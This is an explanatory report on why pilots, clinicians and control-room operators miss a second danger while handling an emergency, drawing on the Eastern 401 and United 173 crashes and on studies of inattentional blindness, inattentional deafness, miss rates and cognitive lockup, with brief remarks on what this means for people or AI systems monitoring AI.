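# Noticing a second danger during an emergency: human operators, alarms and the monitoring of AI systems

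## What a second danger during an emergency is, and how it can be missed

People who run aircraft, power stations and other hazardous systems usually stay responsible for the whole system while they deal with an emergency in one part of it. If something else goes wrong, the people who ought to notice are already busy with the first problem. Accident investigators and psychologists have studied this problem since at least the 1970s, often in aviation and nuclear power, and people who monitor AI systems now face it too. The best-known case is the crash of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 in Florida in 1972.

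### Eastern Air Lines flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people aboard, was approaching Miami. The crew lowered the landing gear, but the green light that confirms the nose wheel is locked did not come on. The captain abandoned the approach. The first officer climbed to 2,000 feet and, on the captain's order, engaged the autopilot. Air traffic control sent the aircraft west over the Everglades. There was no moon, and there were few lights on the ground. The first officer pulled out the light's lens assembly but could not get it back in. The captain helped him, and twice told the flight engineer to climb down into a bay below the cockpit and check the gear through an optical sight.

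The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed the last five minutes from the flight recorders. The times below come from its report, *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 288 | The autopilot drops out of the mode that holds altitude. The aircraft sinks 100 feet before a pitch-up input stops it. |
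| 160 | Engine power begins to fall in steps, and the aircraft starts to descend. |
| 94 | A half-second chord sounds in the cockpit, because the aircraft is now 250 feet off its selected altitude. Nobody comments and nobody corrects the pitch. |
| 32 | A controller who has just seen a reading of 900 feet on his radar asks how things are "comin' along out there". |
| 28 | The crew reply that they would like to turn back to the airport. |
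| 7 | The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude." |
| 2 | The radio altimeter begins to beep. |

Ninety-nine people died in the crash, and two more died later of their injuries. Both bulbs in the green light had burned out. The nose gear was locked in position and the crew could have landed safely, according to *Lockheed Model L-1011*, an account of the accident by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

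When this type of aircraft strayed 250 feet from the altitude the pilots had selected, a chord sounded once and an amber light then flashed continuously. Eastern's version of the warning system disabled the light below 2,500 feet, so at 2,000 feet the only alert was the chord, which lasted half a second. The altimeters and vertical speed indicators did show the descent. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the final four minutes. It also found that the captain had not made sure that one pilot was watching the progress of the flight.

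The aircraft had no serious fault. The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned on the control column as he turned to speak to the flight engineer, hard enough to release the altitude hold. It also believed that one or both pilots then pulled back the throttles deliberately, probably to correct the airspeed, without checking the other instruments. If so, the crew flew the aircraft into the ground through their own small adjustments while they were preoccupied with a light bulb.

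### Primary events and secondary anomalies

The *primary event* is the emergency that the operators already know about and are handling. A *secondary anomaly* is a different, dangerous change in the monitored system that begins or becomes visible while they are handling the primary event. On flight 401, the primary event was the dark landing-gear light and the secondary anomaly was the descent. "Primary" means only that the crew knew of the event first, and it may be less serious than the secondary anomaly.

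Secondary anomalies can arise in three ways:

- **By coincidence.** The second fault has nothing to do with the first. Experimenters often build this case into simulators, for instance with a second fault in a separate part of a simulated heating plant.
- **As a consequence of the primary event.** One failure brings on another. A mild example comes from United Airlines flight 173, which crashed near Portland, Oregon, in 1978. A corroded part let the right landing gear fall free when the crew lowered it, and the fall disabled the switch that would have told them that the gear was locked.
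- **As a consequence of the response.** The operators, or the automation they have switched on, create the new danger while they deal with the old one. Flight 401 belongs here, and so does the way in which flight 173 ended: the crew circled while they worked on the landing gear, and ran out of fuel.

This distinction affects how often to expect a second danger. Suppose that unrelated dangerous faults arise in a plant once in 10,000 hours. The chance of one arising during a one-hour emergency is then about 1 in 10,000, and a manager might reasonably decide to worry about other things. But that calculation leaves out dangers caused by the emergency itself. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) shows that the aircraft had about 13,334 pounds of fuel when it began to circle and burned about 220 pounds a minute. At that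 rate, the engines were certain to stop in roughly an hour unless the crew landed first. Two famous accidents are too few to show how common each kind of danger is, but operators who prepare only for coincidences are probably preparing for the rarest kind.

The origin of the danger also affects where people look. A crew has no particular reason to check a part of the system unconnected with its problem, and may have even less reason to check something it has just made safe. The pilots of flight 401 had climbed to a safe altitude and engaged the autopilot to reduce their workload, but the plane then lost altitude.

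### The chain from signal to action

Before anyone deals with a secondary anomaly, five things have to happen in order:

1. The system shows a signal.
2. Someone sees or hears it.
3. That person understands it as a separate problem.
4. That person, or whoever is in charge, ranks it correctly against the current task.
5. Someone acts in time.

Four of these steps closely match categories in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016), which reviewed thousands of papers and reports. It sorts the mental work of plant operators into detecting and noticing, understanding, decisionmaking, action, and teamwork. The chain above has no separate step for teamwork because a crew can lose a signal between two people at any point. It adds a step for showing the signal because a designer can get that wrong before any operator is involved.

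**Showing the signal.** Eastern's amber light was inhibited, so the crew had no light to see. The change of autopilot mode was a subtler case. When the altitude hold disengaged, the normal indication was that one light on the glare shield went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the panels in front of the pilots, so they would have had to notice that something was missing. The FAA warns that a training film of the accident includes the flashing amber light, so viewers may think the crew overlooked two warnings when there was only one brief tone.

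A person can miss a second danger by failing to see or hear it. *Inattentional blindness* is the failure to report something in plain view because attention is on another task. In the standard demonstration, many people following a filmed basketball game do not notice a person in a gorilla suit on screen. *Inattentional deafness* is the same failure for a sound loud enough to hear, such as an alarm.

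Psychologists disagree about what causes the deafness. One explanation is perceptual load, the amount a person has to take in from the task. In an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie, most people doing a demanding visual task failed to report a tone that most people doing an easy one reported. But Murphy and colleagues looked for such an effect in four experiments with sounds and did not find it, as *The unnoticed zoo* recounts. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, which used an air traffic control task, points instead to cognitive load, particularly the mental arithmetic of working out headings. If cognitive load is the cause, a less cluttered screen will do little to prevent the deafness.

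*Attentional tunnelling* is the wider habit of keeping attention on one thing for too long, given the harm likely to result from neglecting everything else. This definition comes from Wickens (2005) and is quoted in *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016). Under it, concentration alone is not tunnelling. Wickens's paper, *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, counts fault management among the conditions that produce tunnelling. The definition covers being stuck on a source of information, a theory about what is wrong, or a goal. Someone stuck on a display may never see the signal, someone stuck on a theory may misread it, and someone stuck on a goal may put off responding to it. "The crew tunnelled" is a fair description of many accidents, but it does not identify which of these failures occurred.

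**Understanding it as separate.** *Masking* occurs when a second fault is hidden because its signs look like effects of the first. An operator who expects odd readings from a damaged pump will tend to blame the pump for every odd reading that follows. People can also explain a signal away for reasons unrelated to the primary event. The Miami controller, who was outside the emergency, did this. Half a minute before the crash, his display showed 900 feet for an aircraft that should have been at 2,000. He testified that he had no doubt at that moment about its safety, since the equipment was known for momentary errors and he would have wanted more than one radar sweep to confirm the reading. He asked the crew a question that, as the FAA notes, did not mention altitude, and their prompt, cheerful reply helped to reassure him. He also had five other flights to look after.

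**Ranking it against the current task.** *Cognitive lockup* is the tendency to finish dealing with one fault before turning to another, even when the other is more urgent. The term goes back to Moray and Rotenberg, whose 1989 experiment had operators supervise a plant with overlapping faults. Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, in *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering*, offer a simple account of how it might work. Every goal that a pilot could pursue has a priority, which grows the longer the goal waits. Dropping one task for another also has a cost, because the pilot must catch up with a new situation. In their model the pilot switches only if

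priority of the new goal > priority of the current goal + cost of switching.

If the current goal has a priority of 5 and the penalty for switching is 2, a new goal with a priority of 6 has to wait, although it matters more. The penalty rises when the work requires more than about three quarters of the time available. An emergency can therefore raise the priority a second problem needs to get attention, just when that problem would do the most harm. The model was built to help designers, and its numbers should not be taken as measurements of real crews, but it shows how someone can see a danger, understand it and still have what seems to them a good reason to leave it for later.

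The crew of flight 173 noticed that their fuel was running low and talked about it, but did not act in time. With about 5,000 pounds left, the first officer asked the captain for the fuel reading. The captain answered "Five" and remarked that the pump lights were starting to blink. The flight engineer warned that another fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here", but the captain had him tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds. When the engineer later reported about 3,000 pounds "and that's it", the captain said "Okay" and began discussing what to do if the landing gear collapsed on touchdown. The crew asked for clearance to approach the airport only after an engine had failed, and ten people died.

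That chain broke somewhere after the seeing and hearing, but it is hard to say exactly where. The NTSB concluded that the crew had failed to relate the fuel to the time and distance from the airport, which is a failure of understanding. It also held that the two junior officers either did not fully grasp the situation or did not get their concern across to the captain, and it did not decide which. Apparently nobody had the specific job of watching the fuel.

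### Why the broken link matters to a designer

A louder or longer alarm may well help when nobody heard the signal. After the Miami crash, where the crew had missed a half-second sound, the NTSB sensibly recommended that the amber light also flash at low altitudes. That change would not have helped flight 173. Its captain had read out the fuel figure himself, and a louder reminder would not have changed his priorities. He needed a deadline for starting the approach, or a colleague with the standing to insist on one.

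Louder alarms can also do harm. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* lists three explanations for pilots who do not respond to auditory warnings. They may have stopped trusting the system after too many false alarms. They may find the noise so stressful that they silence it before working out what it means. Or they may not have heard it. Extra volume might help pilots who did not hear the alarm, but it would probably make the stress worse. If the problem is mistrust, the designer has to reduce the false alarms.

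The record of an accident often does not show which explanation is right. The NTSB found that the crew of flight 401 did not hear the chord, and it had good grounds, since nobody mentioned the chord or corrected the descent. But a pilot who heard the chord and thought no more of it might also have said nothing. Later, Begault and colleagues described the crew as "ignoring" the warnings, and Mioch and colleagues called the crash the most famous example of cognitive lockup, which suggests that the crew knew of the descent and postponed dealing with it. That is very hard to believe, because five seconds before impact the first officer asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. Anyone who treated the crash as a case of lockup would train pilots to switch tasks sooner and would leave the amber light off.

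Readers who know the evidence on each link can judge whether a proposed alarm, staffing plan, procedure or drill repairs the link most likely to break in a particular control room. They can also judge how far to trust a person overseeing AI systems, or an AI system doing the monitoring, to catch a second danger during an incident.

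## Estimating how often a second signal goes unseen or unheard

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often crews miss a second danger, because nobody writes one when a crew notices the danger in time. Researchers instead put people in a simulator or in front of a recording, arrange for something unexpected to happen, and measure the *miss rate*, which is the share of people or crews who do not report or act on the signal in time. Published miss rates range from zero to 100%, so an estimate for a particular job depends heavily on which experiment most resembles that job.

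### An alarm during a windshear landing

Few experimenters have compared the same people with and without an emergency. Dehais and colleagues (2014) did so in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, with 28 general-aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the military. Each pilot landed twice in a flight simulator. An alarm sounded during both landings, once when nothing else went wrong and once while the pilot was coping with windshear, an abrupt change in the wind that can push a landing aircraft into the ground.

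All 28 pilots noticed the alarm on the quiet landing. During the windshear, 11 of them (39.3%) did not report it or did not react properly. Bad hearing cannot explain this, since they all noticed the alarm on the quiet landing. But the 11 may include pilots who heard the alarm during the windshear and disregarded it.

The sample is small. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a proportion from few cases, runs from about 24% to 58% for the miss rate in the windshear landing. For the quiet landing, zero misses out of 28 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12%. The ranges do not overlap, so the windshear almost certainly made a difference, but 39% is a rough estimate and should not be treated as a general rate for human attention.

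The order of the landings may also have mattered. Only three of the eleven pilots who missed the alarm had flown the quiet landing first. Dehais and colleagues concluded that encountering an alarm once helps a pilot notice it later, and they recommended training on such cases. If half the pilots flew in each order, the miss rates were 3 out of 14 (21%) for those who had already encountered the alarm and 8 out of 14 (57%) for those who had not. With groups this small, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the effect is plausible but far from settled. *Missing critical auditory alarms in aeronautics*, an earlier paper from the same team (Labedan, Menant and colleagues), also reports 8 misses among 14 pilots. These may well be the same eight people, so the paper should not count as a second confirmation.

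If the order effect is real, 57% is the more relevant figure for most control rooms, because operators are unlikely to have rehearsed an hour before the second alarm.

### Pooling the simulator studies

A surprise works only once per person, so most experiments of this kind yield a single yes or no from each pilot. NASA-funded researchers tried to get round this by pooling the results of many small studies. They published the work in several versions, chiefly *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) and *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009). NextGen is the US programme to modernise air traffic, and a "black swan" here is an event that the pilot had no reason to expect.

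The researchers searched journals, conference proceedings and NASA reports for realistic simulations in which pilots faced an unexpected event, such as an engine failure or another aircraft on the runway. They kept a study if its description showed where the event was visible and how much the pilot might have expected it. Thirty-four studies qualified, and about 25 of them gave usable miss rates. The researchers then added up the raw counts, so large studies have the most influence on the pooled rate. For example, if pilots missed 1 event out of 5 in one study and 30 out of 50 in another, the pooled rate would be 31 out of 55.

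Hooey and colleagues left out any event that a pilot could recognise only by combining several cues. Pilots still missed 32% of the remaining events, which were the easy cases, with a clear onset and an obvious response.

| Pilots missed more events when | Miss rate | than when | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| the event was their first surprise | 48% | they had already met one | 29% |
| it appeared inside the cockpit | 39% | it appeared outside the window | 29% |
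| they flew with a head-up display | 39% | they flew without one | 31% |
| they flew with a highway-in-the-sky display (first surprises outside the window only) | 55% | they flew without one | 33% |
| a controller's mistaken instruction came as text only | 69% | it came as text and voice | 38% |

The first row concerns *expectancy*, which is how likely the operator thinks a signal is before it appears. The effect came entirely from events outside the window, where pilots missed 50% of first surprises and 23% of later ones. Inside the cockpit, they missed 41% of both first and later surprises. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots carry over expectations from real flying, where warnings on the panel are fairly common, unlike obstacles on the runway, so the first cockpit event of the session was never a complete surprise. That seems reasonable, but more of the first-surprise studies used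 a highway-in-the-sky display, which raises the miss rate by itself, so the display accounts for some of the 27-point gap for outside events.

The figures for location are less reliable. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper from the same project, gives miss rates of 55% for events outside the cockpit and 19% for events inside it, the reverse of the row above. Yet its conclusion describes an advantage for events in the forward view. The journal article has the fuller analysis and is probably more reliable, but neither is strong enough evidence to base a control room's layout on.

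A head-up display projects flight data onto glass in front of the pilot, who can read it while looking outside. A highway-in-the-sky display draws the planned route in perspective, as a path to fly along. Both are meant to make flying easier, and earlier research found that head-up displays help with most tasks. But pilots who used these displays missed more unexpected events. With a head-up display they missed 36% of those outside the window, compared with 27% without one, even though the display kept their eyes pointed that way. A tool that helps someone handle the primary event may therefore make them more likely to miss a secondary anomaly, and a test that scores only the main task will not detect this.

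Errors in text messages from air traffic control had the highest miss rates in the table. When an instruction was possible but inappropriate, such as a turn onto an occupied taxiway, pilots missed the error 85% of the time if it came as text alone and 50% if they also heard it. For impossible instructions, such as a climb to an altitude below the current one, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Hooey and colleagues took this as a reason for pilots to read such messages aloud to each other.

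These numbers are more reliable than those from any single experiment, but less reliable than the statistical tests suggest. The later surprises include several from the same pilot, which the tests treat as if each came from a different person. The studies also differed in ways that nobody could correct for.

The researchers had also planned to include real accidents, but gave up because in nearly all the relevant NTSB reports the pilots eventually detected the problem, and did so very quickly if it changed how the aircraft handled. Some signals counted as missed in a simulator would therefore be noticed late in an actual flight. The first officer of flight 401 also noticed the altitude, seven seconds before the crash.

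### A model of where pilots look

The pooled data cannot cover displays and procedures that do not exist yet. For those, Wickens and colleagues used a computer model called N-SEEV. The last four letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value, which between them decide where a simulated eye looks next. The published description is in words, and as a sum it comes to:

pull of a location = salience − effort + expectancy + value

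Each term can have its own weight. Salience is mostly contrast with the background. Effort grows with the distance the eye has to travel. Expectancy is how often something changes at a location, also called its bandwidth. Value is the priority of the task the location serves, multiplied by how relevant an event there would be to that task.

The N in N-SEEV stands for noticing. Once the simulated eye is moving round the cockpit, the modellers make an event appear and record how long the eye takes to land on it. The eye makes two fixations a second, and the event counts as missed if the eye has not landed on it within 7.5 seconds, or 15 fixations. In a simplified version where every fixation is independent, reducing the share of fixations an event attracts from 10% to 5% would raise its chance of going unseen from 21% to 46%.

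The highway-in-the-sky display is a good example. The event is an object outside the window that the pilot has no reason to expect, so its expectancy is zero. For a pilot with the display, the modellers set both the value and the expectancy of the main flight instrument to 1.0, the maximum. For a pilot without it, they set these to 0.3 and 0.4, and raised the value of the outside view from 0.3 to 0.5. They also raised the value of a few other instruments by 20%, since this pilot would need them to stay on course. The simulated pilot without the display therefore looks outside more and finds the object more often. Over 1,000 runs of each version, the display increased the miss rate in the model by about 23 percentage points, compared with 22 in the pooled studies.

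The model did less well on the other two comparisons. The slopes that Wickens and colleagues report imply that it predicted a location effect of about 11 points, compared with 18 in the studies, and an expectancy effect of about 10 points, compared with 27. They attribute the second shortfall partly to the highway-display confound. They also suggest that the first surprise may differ in kind from later ones, whereas the model represents the difference as one of degree. If they are right, a crew that thinks a second fault is unlikely may be much more likely to notice one than a crew that has never considered the possibility.

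Across all six conditions, the correlation between predicted and observed miss rates was 0.73. With only six points, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. The 7.5-second limit is also a weak point, because the modellers admit they chose it as the best fit to the data, including these data. It is reasonable to use the model to rank designs, but its estimates of absolute miss rates are doubtful.

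Only one estimate closely matches the situation of a pilot handling an emergency while something unrelated goes wrong, and it comes from a model. The simulated pilot had to keep clear of other aircraft by watching a traffic display, and had a 52% chance of missing a completely unexpected event outside. Adding an engine failure raised the figure to 83%. The conference paper gives 62% without the engine failure and the same 83% with it. But the modellers represented the engine failure by narrowing the simulated pilot's field of view. They assumed attentional tunnelling and calculated its effect, so the 83% should not go into a safety case as a measurement.

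### Clinicians who looked and did not see

The model counts an event as noticed once the eye reaches it, but an experiment with radiologists shows that this overestimates how often people notice events. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which Drew and colleagues had 24 radiologists search chest scans for lung nodules. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those twenty had looked straight at it.

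Radiologists also miss abnormalities that matter to a patient, at rates that are lower than for the gorilla but still worrying. They could fairly say that finding a gorilla is not part of their work. Williams and colleagues gave 50 radiologists a similar nodule search in which the final scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three of the 50 did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, an area that radiologists do not need to examine when searching for lung nodules.

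Surgeons, like pilots, can miss unexpected things when using a display designed to help them. Dixon and colleagues placed a stray screw and a displaced optic nerve in a cadaver, then had surgeons and trainees steer a camera through it. Of the 17 who used an ordinary camera view, 12 noticed at least one of the two, compared with one of the 15 who saw the anatomy outlined on the picture, although the second group steered more accurately. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found no such drop in noticing when surgeons only watched a video with outlines added and did not have to manage the equipment, which suggests that workload explains at least part of the effect.

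The same experiment gives some support to the idea of a narrowed view. Some of the surgeons had to count the movements of two instruments while they watched, and others had no set task. About 90% of both groups noticed a suture in the middle of the picture, but only 3 of the 39 surgeons who were counting noticed a swab near the edge, compared with 16 of the 34 without a task.

*Failure to perceive clinical events*, by Greig, Higham and Nobre, reports the closest medical experiment to an emergency with a second danger inside it. They showed 142 volunteers with varying experience of resuscitation a short video of a simulated cardiac arrest with planted changes. In one of these, the patient's oxygen supply came disconnected partway through. Afterwards the volunteers described anything unusual they had seen and then ticked events on a list. All but one missed at least one of the changes, and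 108 (76%) missed the disconnected oxygen.

Experience helped only a little. Hults and colleagues report that 20% of people with basic or no training noticed the disconnection, compared with 23% of those with advanced training and 30% of the experts. Thirty of the 43 experts missed it. For this one event, the gap between the least and most trained groups is small enough to be due to chance, although Greig and colleagues report that expertise did improve detection generally.

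The 76% figure may not hold at a real bedside. The viewers were not treating anyone, and they could not turn their heads or touch the equipment. They also answered after the video had ended, so some may have seen the disconnection and forgotten it. However, Hults and colleagues point out that the video contained other odd changes before the oxygen failed. A viewer who spotted one of those would have started looking for more, which should have made the oxygen failure easier to notice. For *Perceptual Error in Medical Practice* (2016), Greig later ran a simulated cardiac arrest with clinicians taking part. They missed fewer things than the viewers had, though some of what they missed could have had serious consequences. He concluded that the rate depends heavily on the method used to test for it.

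Expertise can make people less likely to notice a second signal. In an experiment by Ho and colleagues, medical students and anaesthetists watched a video of an operation and reported abnormalities. When the patient's head moved, 83% of the students noticed, compared with 42% of the anaesthetists, who were probably concentrating on heart and breathing. But in a simulated traffic stop, a third of experienced police officers failed to see a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. Experience seems to help when the job has taught people to look for the second signal, and is much less likely to help with a danger that nobody in the profession has met.

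### Whether a busy person hears the alarm at all

Most of the evidence so far concerns vision, but control rooms rely on sound because nobody can look everywhere. The experiments behind the dispute over perceptual load give some idea of how large the effect on hearing may be.

Perceptual-load theory grew out of experiments in which Lavie asked people to identify a target letter, shown either alone or among five others. A distracting letter off to one side affected them only when the target stood alone. Lavie proposed that a task with a lot to take in uses up the capacity that would otherwise go to irrelevant things. She and Macdonald then tested whether people would notice a brief tone during a visual task. *The unnoticed zoo* reports that 21 out of 28 people noticed it when the task was easy, and only seven when it was hard. That is a huge effect by the standards of psychology, but Murphy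 and colleagues did not find it in their experiments with sounds.

The two results may not conflict. Macdonald and Lavie gave people a difficult visual task, which may cause them to miss more sounds than a difficult listening task does. The original effect could also be a chance result from a small sample, or it could depend on details of the task that nobody has identified. Until someone resolves this, the finding is too weak to support a rule about how much a screen may contain before operators stop hearing alarms.

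Macdonald and Lavie could also produce the deafness only once per person. Once people knew about the tone, they tended to hear it, as pilots who had already heard the cockpit alarm seem to have done. So Giraudet, Causse and colleagues, in *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, designed a task to produce many misses in each listener. Fifteen engineering students watched short clips of an instrument display and decided whether an aircraft could land. During each clip, one of two similar tones played, and the students had to report the rarer one. In the hard trials, the display showed wind and heading problems that changed the rules for a safe landing, which made the decision harder while adding very little to the display.

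The students missed 3% of the rare tones when they ignored the landing task, 21.7% when they made easy landing decisions and 31.9% when they made hard ones. The researchers warn against reading much into the first increase, because the students had only one response to make when they ignored the landing task. The fair comparison is between easy and hard decisions, where the extra mental work raised the miss rate by about ten percentage points. The students also varied widely, and one missed 82.5% of the tones in the easy trials.

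The researchers recorded the students' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The *P300* is a rise in voltage that occurs when a person recognizes that a sound they are listening for matters, typically 300 to 600 milliseconds after the sound. The *N100* comes earlier and reflects the first processing of the sound in the brain's hearing areas. As the landing task got harder, the average P300 to the rare tones fell from 6.1 microvolts to 1.6 and then to about −0.8, but the N100 did not reliably change.

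This is evidence against the view that people hear alarms and choose to ignore them. A student who recognised the tone but chose not to report it would presumably still have produced a P300. False reports also stayed between 3% and 4% in both conditions, so the students had not simply become more reluctant to press the button. The researchers conclude that the brain registers the sound but then does not attend to it.

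The timing of the failure is less certain. In *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, pilots responded to alarms while flying a real aircraft under high workload. When they missed an alarm, their brain responses were less consistent between 120 and 230 milliseconds after the sound, a period in which Giraudet and colleagues had seen no change in the size of the N100. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because consistency and size are different measures, but the pilot study suggests that some alarms are lost earlier. If so, a clearer message in the alarm would not help in those cases, because the failure happens before the pilot processes the message.

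These recordings are a research tool for now. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* proposes using them to compare alarm designs in advance and to find the conditions in which people miss sounds. According to the paper, monitoring a working operator live is much harder, because the brain's response to a single alarm is weak compared with everything else the electrodes pick up.

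The students had an advantage over most of the people in this section because they knew the tones were coming. Hults and colleagues would call the students' task a test of divided attention, because inattentional blindness in the strict sense requires that the person has no reason to expect the signal. Control-room staff are probably somewhere between the two, since they know that alarms exist but don't expect one at that moment. Even with their advantage, the students kept missing tones through 400 trials with no clear improvement, which is worrying. However, the tones differed by only 50 hertz, and a real alarm should be easier to tell apart.

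### Using these rates to plan a watch

A manager who wants to use a number from this research in a risk assessment would have to adjust it in several ways, some of which would raise it and others lower it.

Most of the rates describe one person. Many of the pooled pilot studies used a single pilot in a light aircraft, and Hooey and colleagues presume that a two-person crew would miss less. How much less depends on whether the second person is absorbed in the same problem. People are also much more likely to notice a warning light that stays on for ten minutes than an alarm that lasts half a second, and the model's 7.5-second limit would be far too strict for a slow leak in a chemical plant. Both points suggest that operators in many control rooms will have lower miss rates than those published.

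The lack of real emergencies, by contrast, suggests that these miss rates are too low. In the typical first-surprise study, the event came at the end of a series of landings in which nothing had failed, so the pilot was busy with ordinary flying. In the windshear experiment, the one exception, the emergency raised the miss rate from zero to 39%. Nearly all of these experiments also used signals with an obvious meaning. A secondary anomaly that looks like part of the primary event should be harder to catch than any signal in the table above.

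There is little sign that employers could solve the problem by picking out and hiring people who notice more. Simons and colleagues, cited by Hults and colleagues, combined 38 articles on individual differences and found hardly any link between standard tests of cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects. The tests do predict how well people divide their attention between things they expect, so using them to select staff may help with alarms that staff already have in mind.

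A planner could reasonably assume that a lone operator who is busy with an emergency will miss a brief, unexpected signal between a quarter and a half of the time. Anyone who claims a miss rate below 10% for that situation should have measurements from unannounced drills at their own site. Operators' opinions are not a substitute for these measurements. Greig also surveyed healthcare staff about such errors and found that they considerably overestimated how much they would notice.

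## Telling a missed signal from one that was put off

A miss rate includes everyone who failed to act in time, even people who noticed the signal but carried on with their first task, as some pilots in the windshear experiment may have done. This is called cognitive lockup, but some of the experiments that made the term well known do not distinguish it from failing to notice the signal.

### Experiments with overlapping faults

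In their 1989 experiment, Moray and Rotenberg asked people to supervise a simulated thermal-hydraulic plant with four subsystems. One scenario had a single fault. In another, a second fault appeared in a different subsystem before anyone could have fixed the first. The researchers recorded eye movements as well as control actions. According to Mioch and colleagues, people took much longer to turn their attention to the second fault than to the first, and Moray and Rotenberg attributed the delay to people's limited capacity to process information.

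If the delay came before anyone looked at the second subsystem, it was a failure to monitor. Even if people chose to stop checking the rest of the plant, they could not have chosen to postpone a particular fault they didn't know about. So the experiment behind the term may have partly measured people's failure to look.

In *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, Kerstholt, Passenier and Schuffel (1994) had 24 second-year students at a maritime institute supervise four independent systems on a simulated ship: navigation, propulsion, electricity and cargo. When a system deviated from normal, the student had to request information, work out the cause and apply the right correction. The researchers varied how many disturbances occurred at once and how often each system failed. The students generally dealt with disturbances one after another, and they neglected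 the other systems while they diagnosed a fault.

A 1996 journal article by Kerstholt and colleagues, with almost the same title, appears to describe the same experiment. It adds that the students could stabilise another faulty system to give themselves more time to diagnose it. Mioch and colleagues report that most participants ignored this option. Lockup could explain this, but the students had also stopped monitoring, so we can't tell how many knew about another fault and left it and how many never noticed it. Kerstholt and colleagues also found large individual differences in strategy and reasoning, so the average result may be a poor guide to any one operator.

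In *Fault management in supervisory control* (2000), Kerstholt and Passenier report the same habit of handling faults in sequence among 39 maritime students who had to deal with false alarms as well as real ones. The false alarms made the students spend longer on each problem and changed how often they checked the systems. This time, the researchers called the habit "tunnel vision".

Meij's *Sticking to plans* (2004) provides better evidence that people put off responding to signals they have noticed. Participants fought fires on a ship in a computer simulation, where two fires could burn at once. They had to click on a fire to show that they had detected it, then diagnose it and choose a treatment. Mioch and colleagues report that people detected the second fire but did not tend to it until they had put out the first. Because the click recorded detection, Meij could rule out a failure to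 monitor as the cause of the delay.

### Too little capacity, or a decision to stay

The two main explanations for lockup are that diagnosing one fault uses up the mental capacity needed to deal with another, and that people could switch but choose to stay because they have already put in effort, have nearly finished, or find that switching takes too much time and effort. If capacity is the problem, a harder first task should make lockup worse, whereas if people are choosing, lockup should depend more on what they expect to gain or lose by leaving.

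Meij made the first fire harder to diagnose and varied when the second one broke out. Neither change affected how strongly people stuck to the first fire. This counts against the capacity explanation, although a fire on a computer screen may never have brought anyone close to the limit of their capacity.

Grootjen and colleagues did stretch people that far in a 2006 study of naval crews dealing with emergencies on a ship. The crews faced three kinds of load: the share of time the work took up, the number of tasks to switch between, and the difficulty of the thinking. When all three were high, the crews no longer knew what to do. Schreuder and Mioch recount in *The effect of time pressure and task completion* (2011) that the crews switched between tasks much more often than the best strategy required, rather than locking up. Slides from TNO (2009), a Dutch applied-research institute, outline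 what seems to be the same programme, with eight scenarios in a frigate control-centre simulator followed by optimal, typical and extreme scenarios on three real ships.

Both results concern what people do about problems they already know of, so they do not rule out that mental capacity affects whether people notice a problem. The engineering students in the previous section did miss more tones when their landing decisions got harder. Together, these findings suggest that mental load makes people more likely to miss a second danger, while something else makes them put off dealing with one they have noticed.

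Schreuder and Mioch tested two other possible factors, time pressure and how much of the current job was already done, using Meij's fire-fighting task with 46 people. Participants asked up to four yes-or-no questions about a fire and then chose one of seven actions. In the test scenarios, an urgent fire broke out while they were dealing with a normal one, either after the first question, with about 25% of the job done, or after the third, with about 75% done. Under low time pressure, people had 55 seconds for the normal fire. Under high time pressure, they had 20 or 25 seconds, and the job took at least 88% of that time. Each person went through all four combinations twice, hidden among 17 other scenarios.

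| Condition | Finished the normal fire first | Average delay before switching |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent fire appeared early in the job | 11% | 4.1 seconds |
| Urgent fire appeared near the end | 43% | 5.9 seconds |
| First attempt at each combination | 34% | 5.8 seconds |
| Second attempt | 21% | 4.1 seconds |

People were about four times as likely to finish the normal fire first when they had nearly put it out. Time pressure made no detectable difference, alone or combined with nearness to completion. The study had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so a small one could still exist. The deadlines were also fixed, and the researchers note that a deadline that shifts as the emergency develops might affect people differently.

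The percentages are more informative than the delays in the last column, which may have come partly from the screen freezing for four seconds whenever someone asked about a normal fire.

Schreuder and Mioch conclude that lockup is a bias in decision-making, which the feeling of being nearly finished can trigger. Their data also fit the explanation that participants acted sensibly without knowing the deadline, since they were not shown how long the urgent fire would take to burn down. Finishing one remaining question would delay the response to the urgent fire by only a few seconds, while finishing three would delay it for much longer, so a sensible person would also stay more often when only one was left. On the second attempt, people who had already seen an urgent fire burn down knew more about the deadline, and they did improve, but nearness to completion still had a clear effect. That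 favours a bias, though two attempts give people little chance to learn a hidden deadline.

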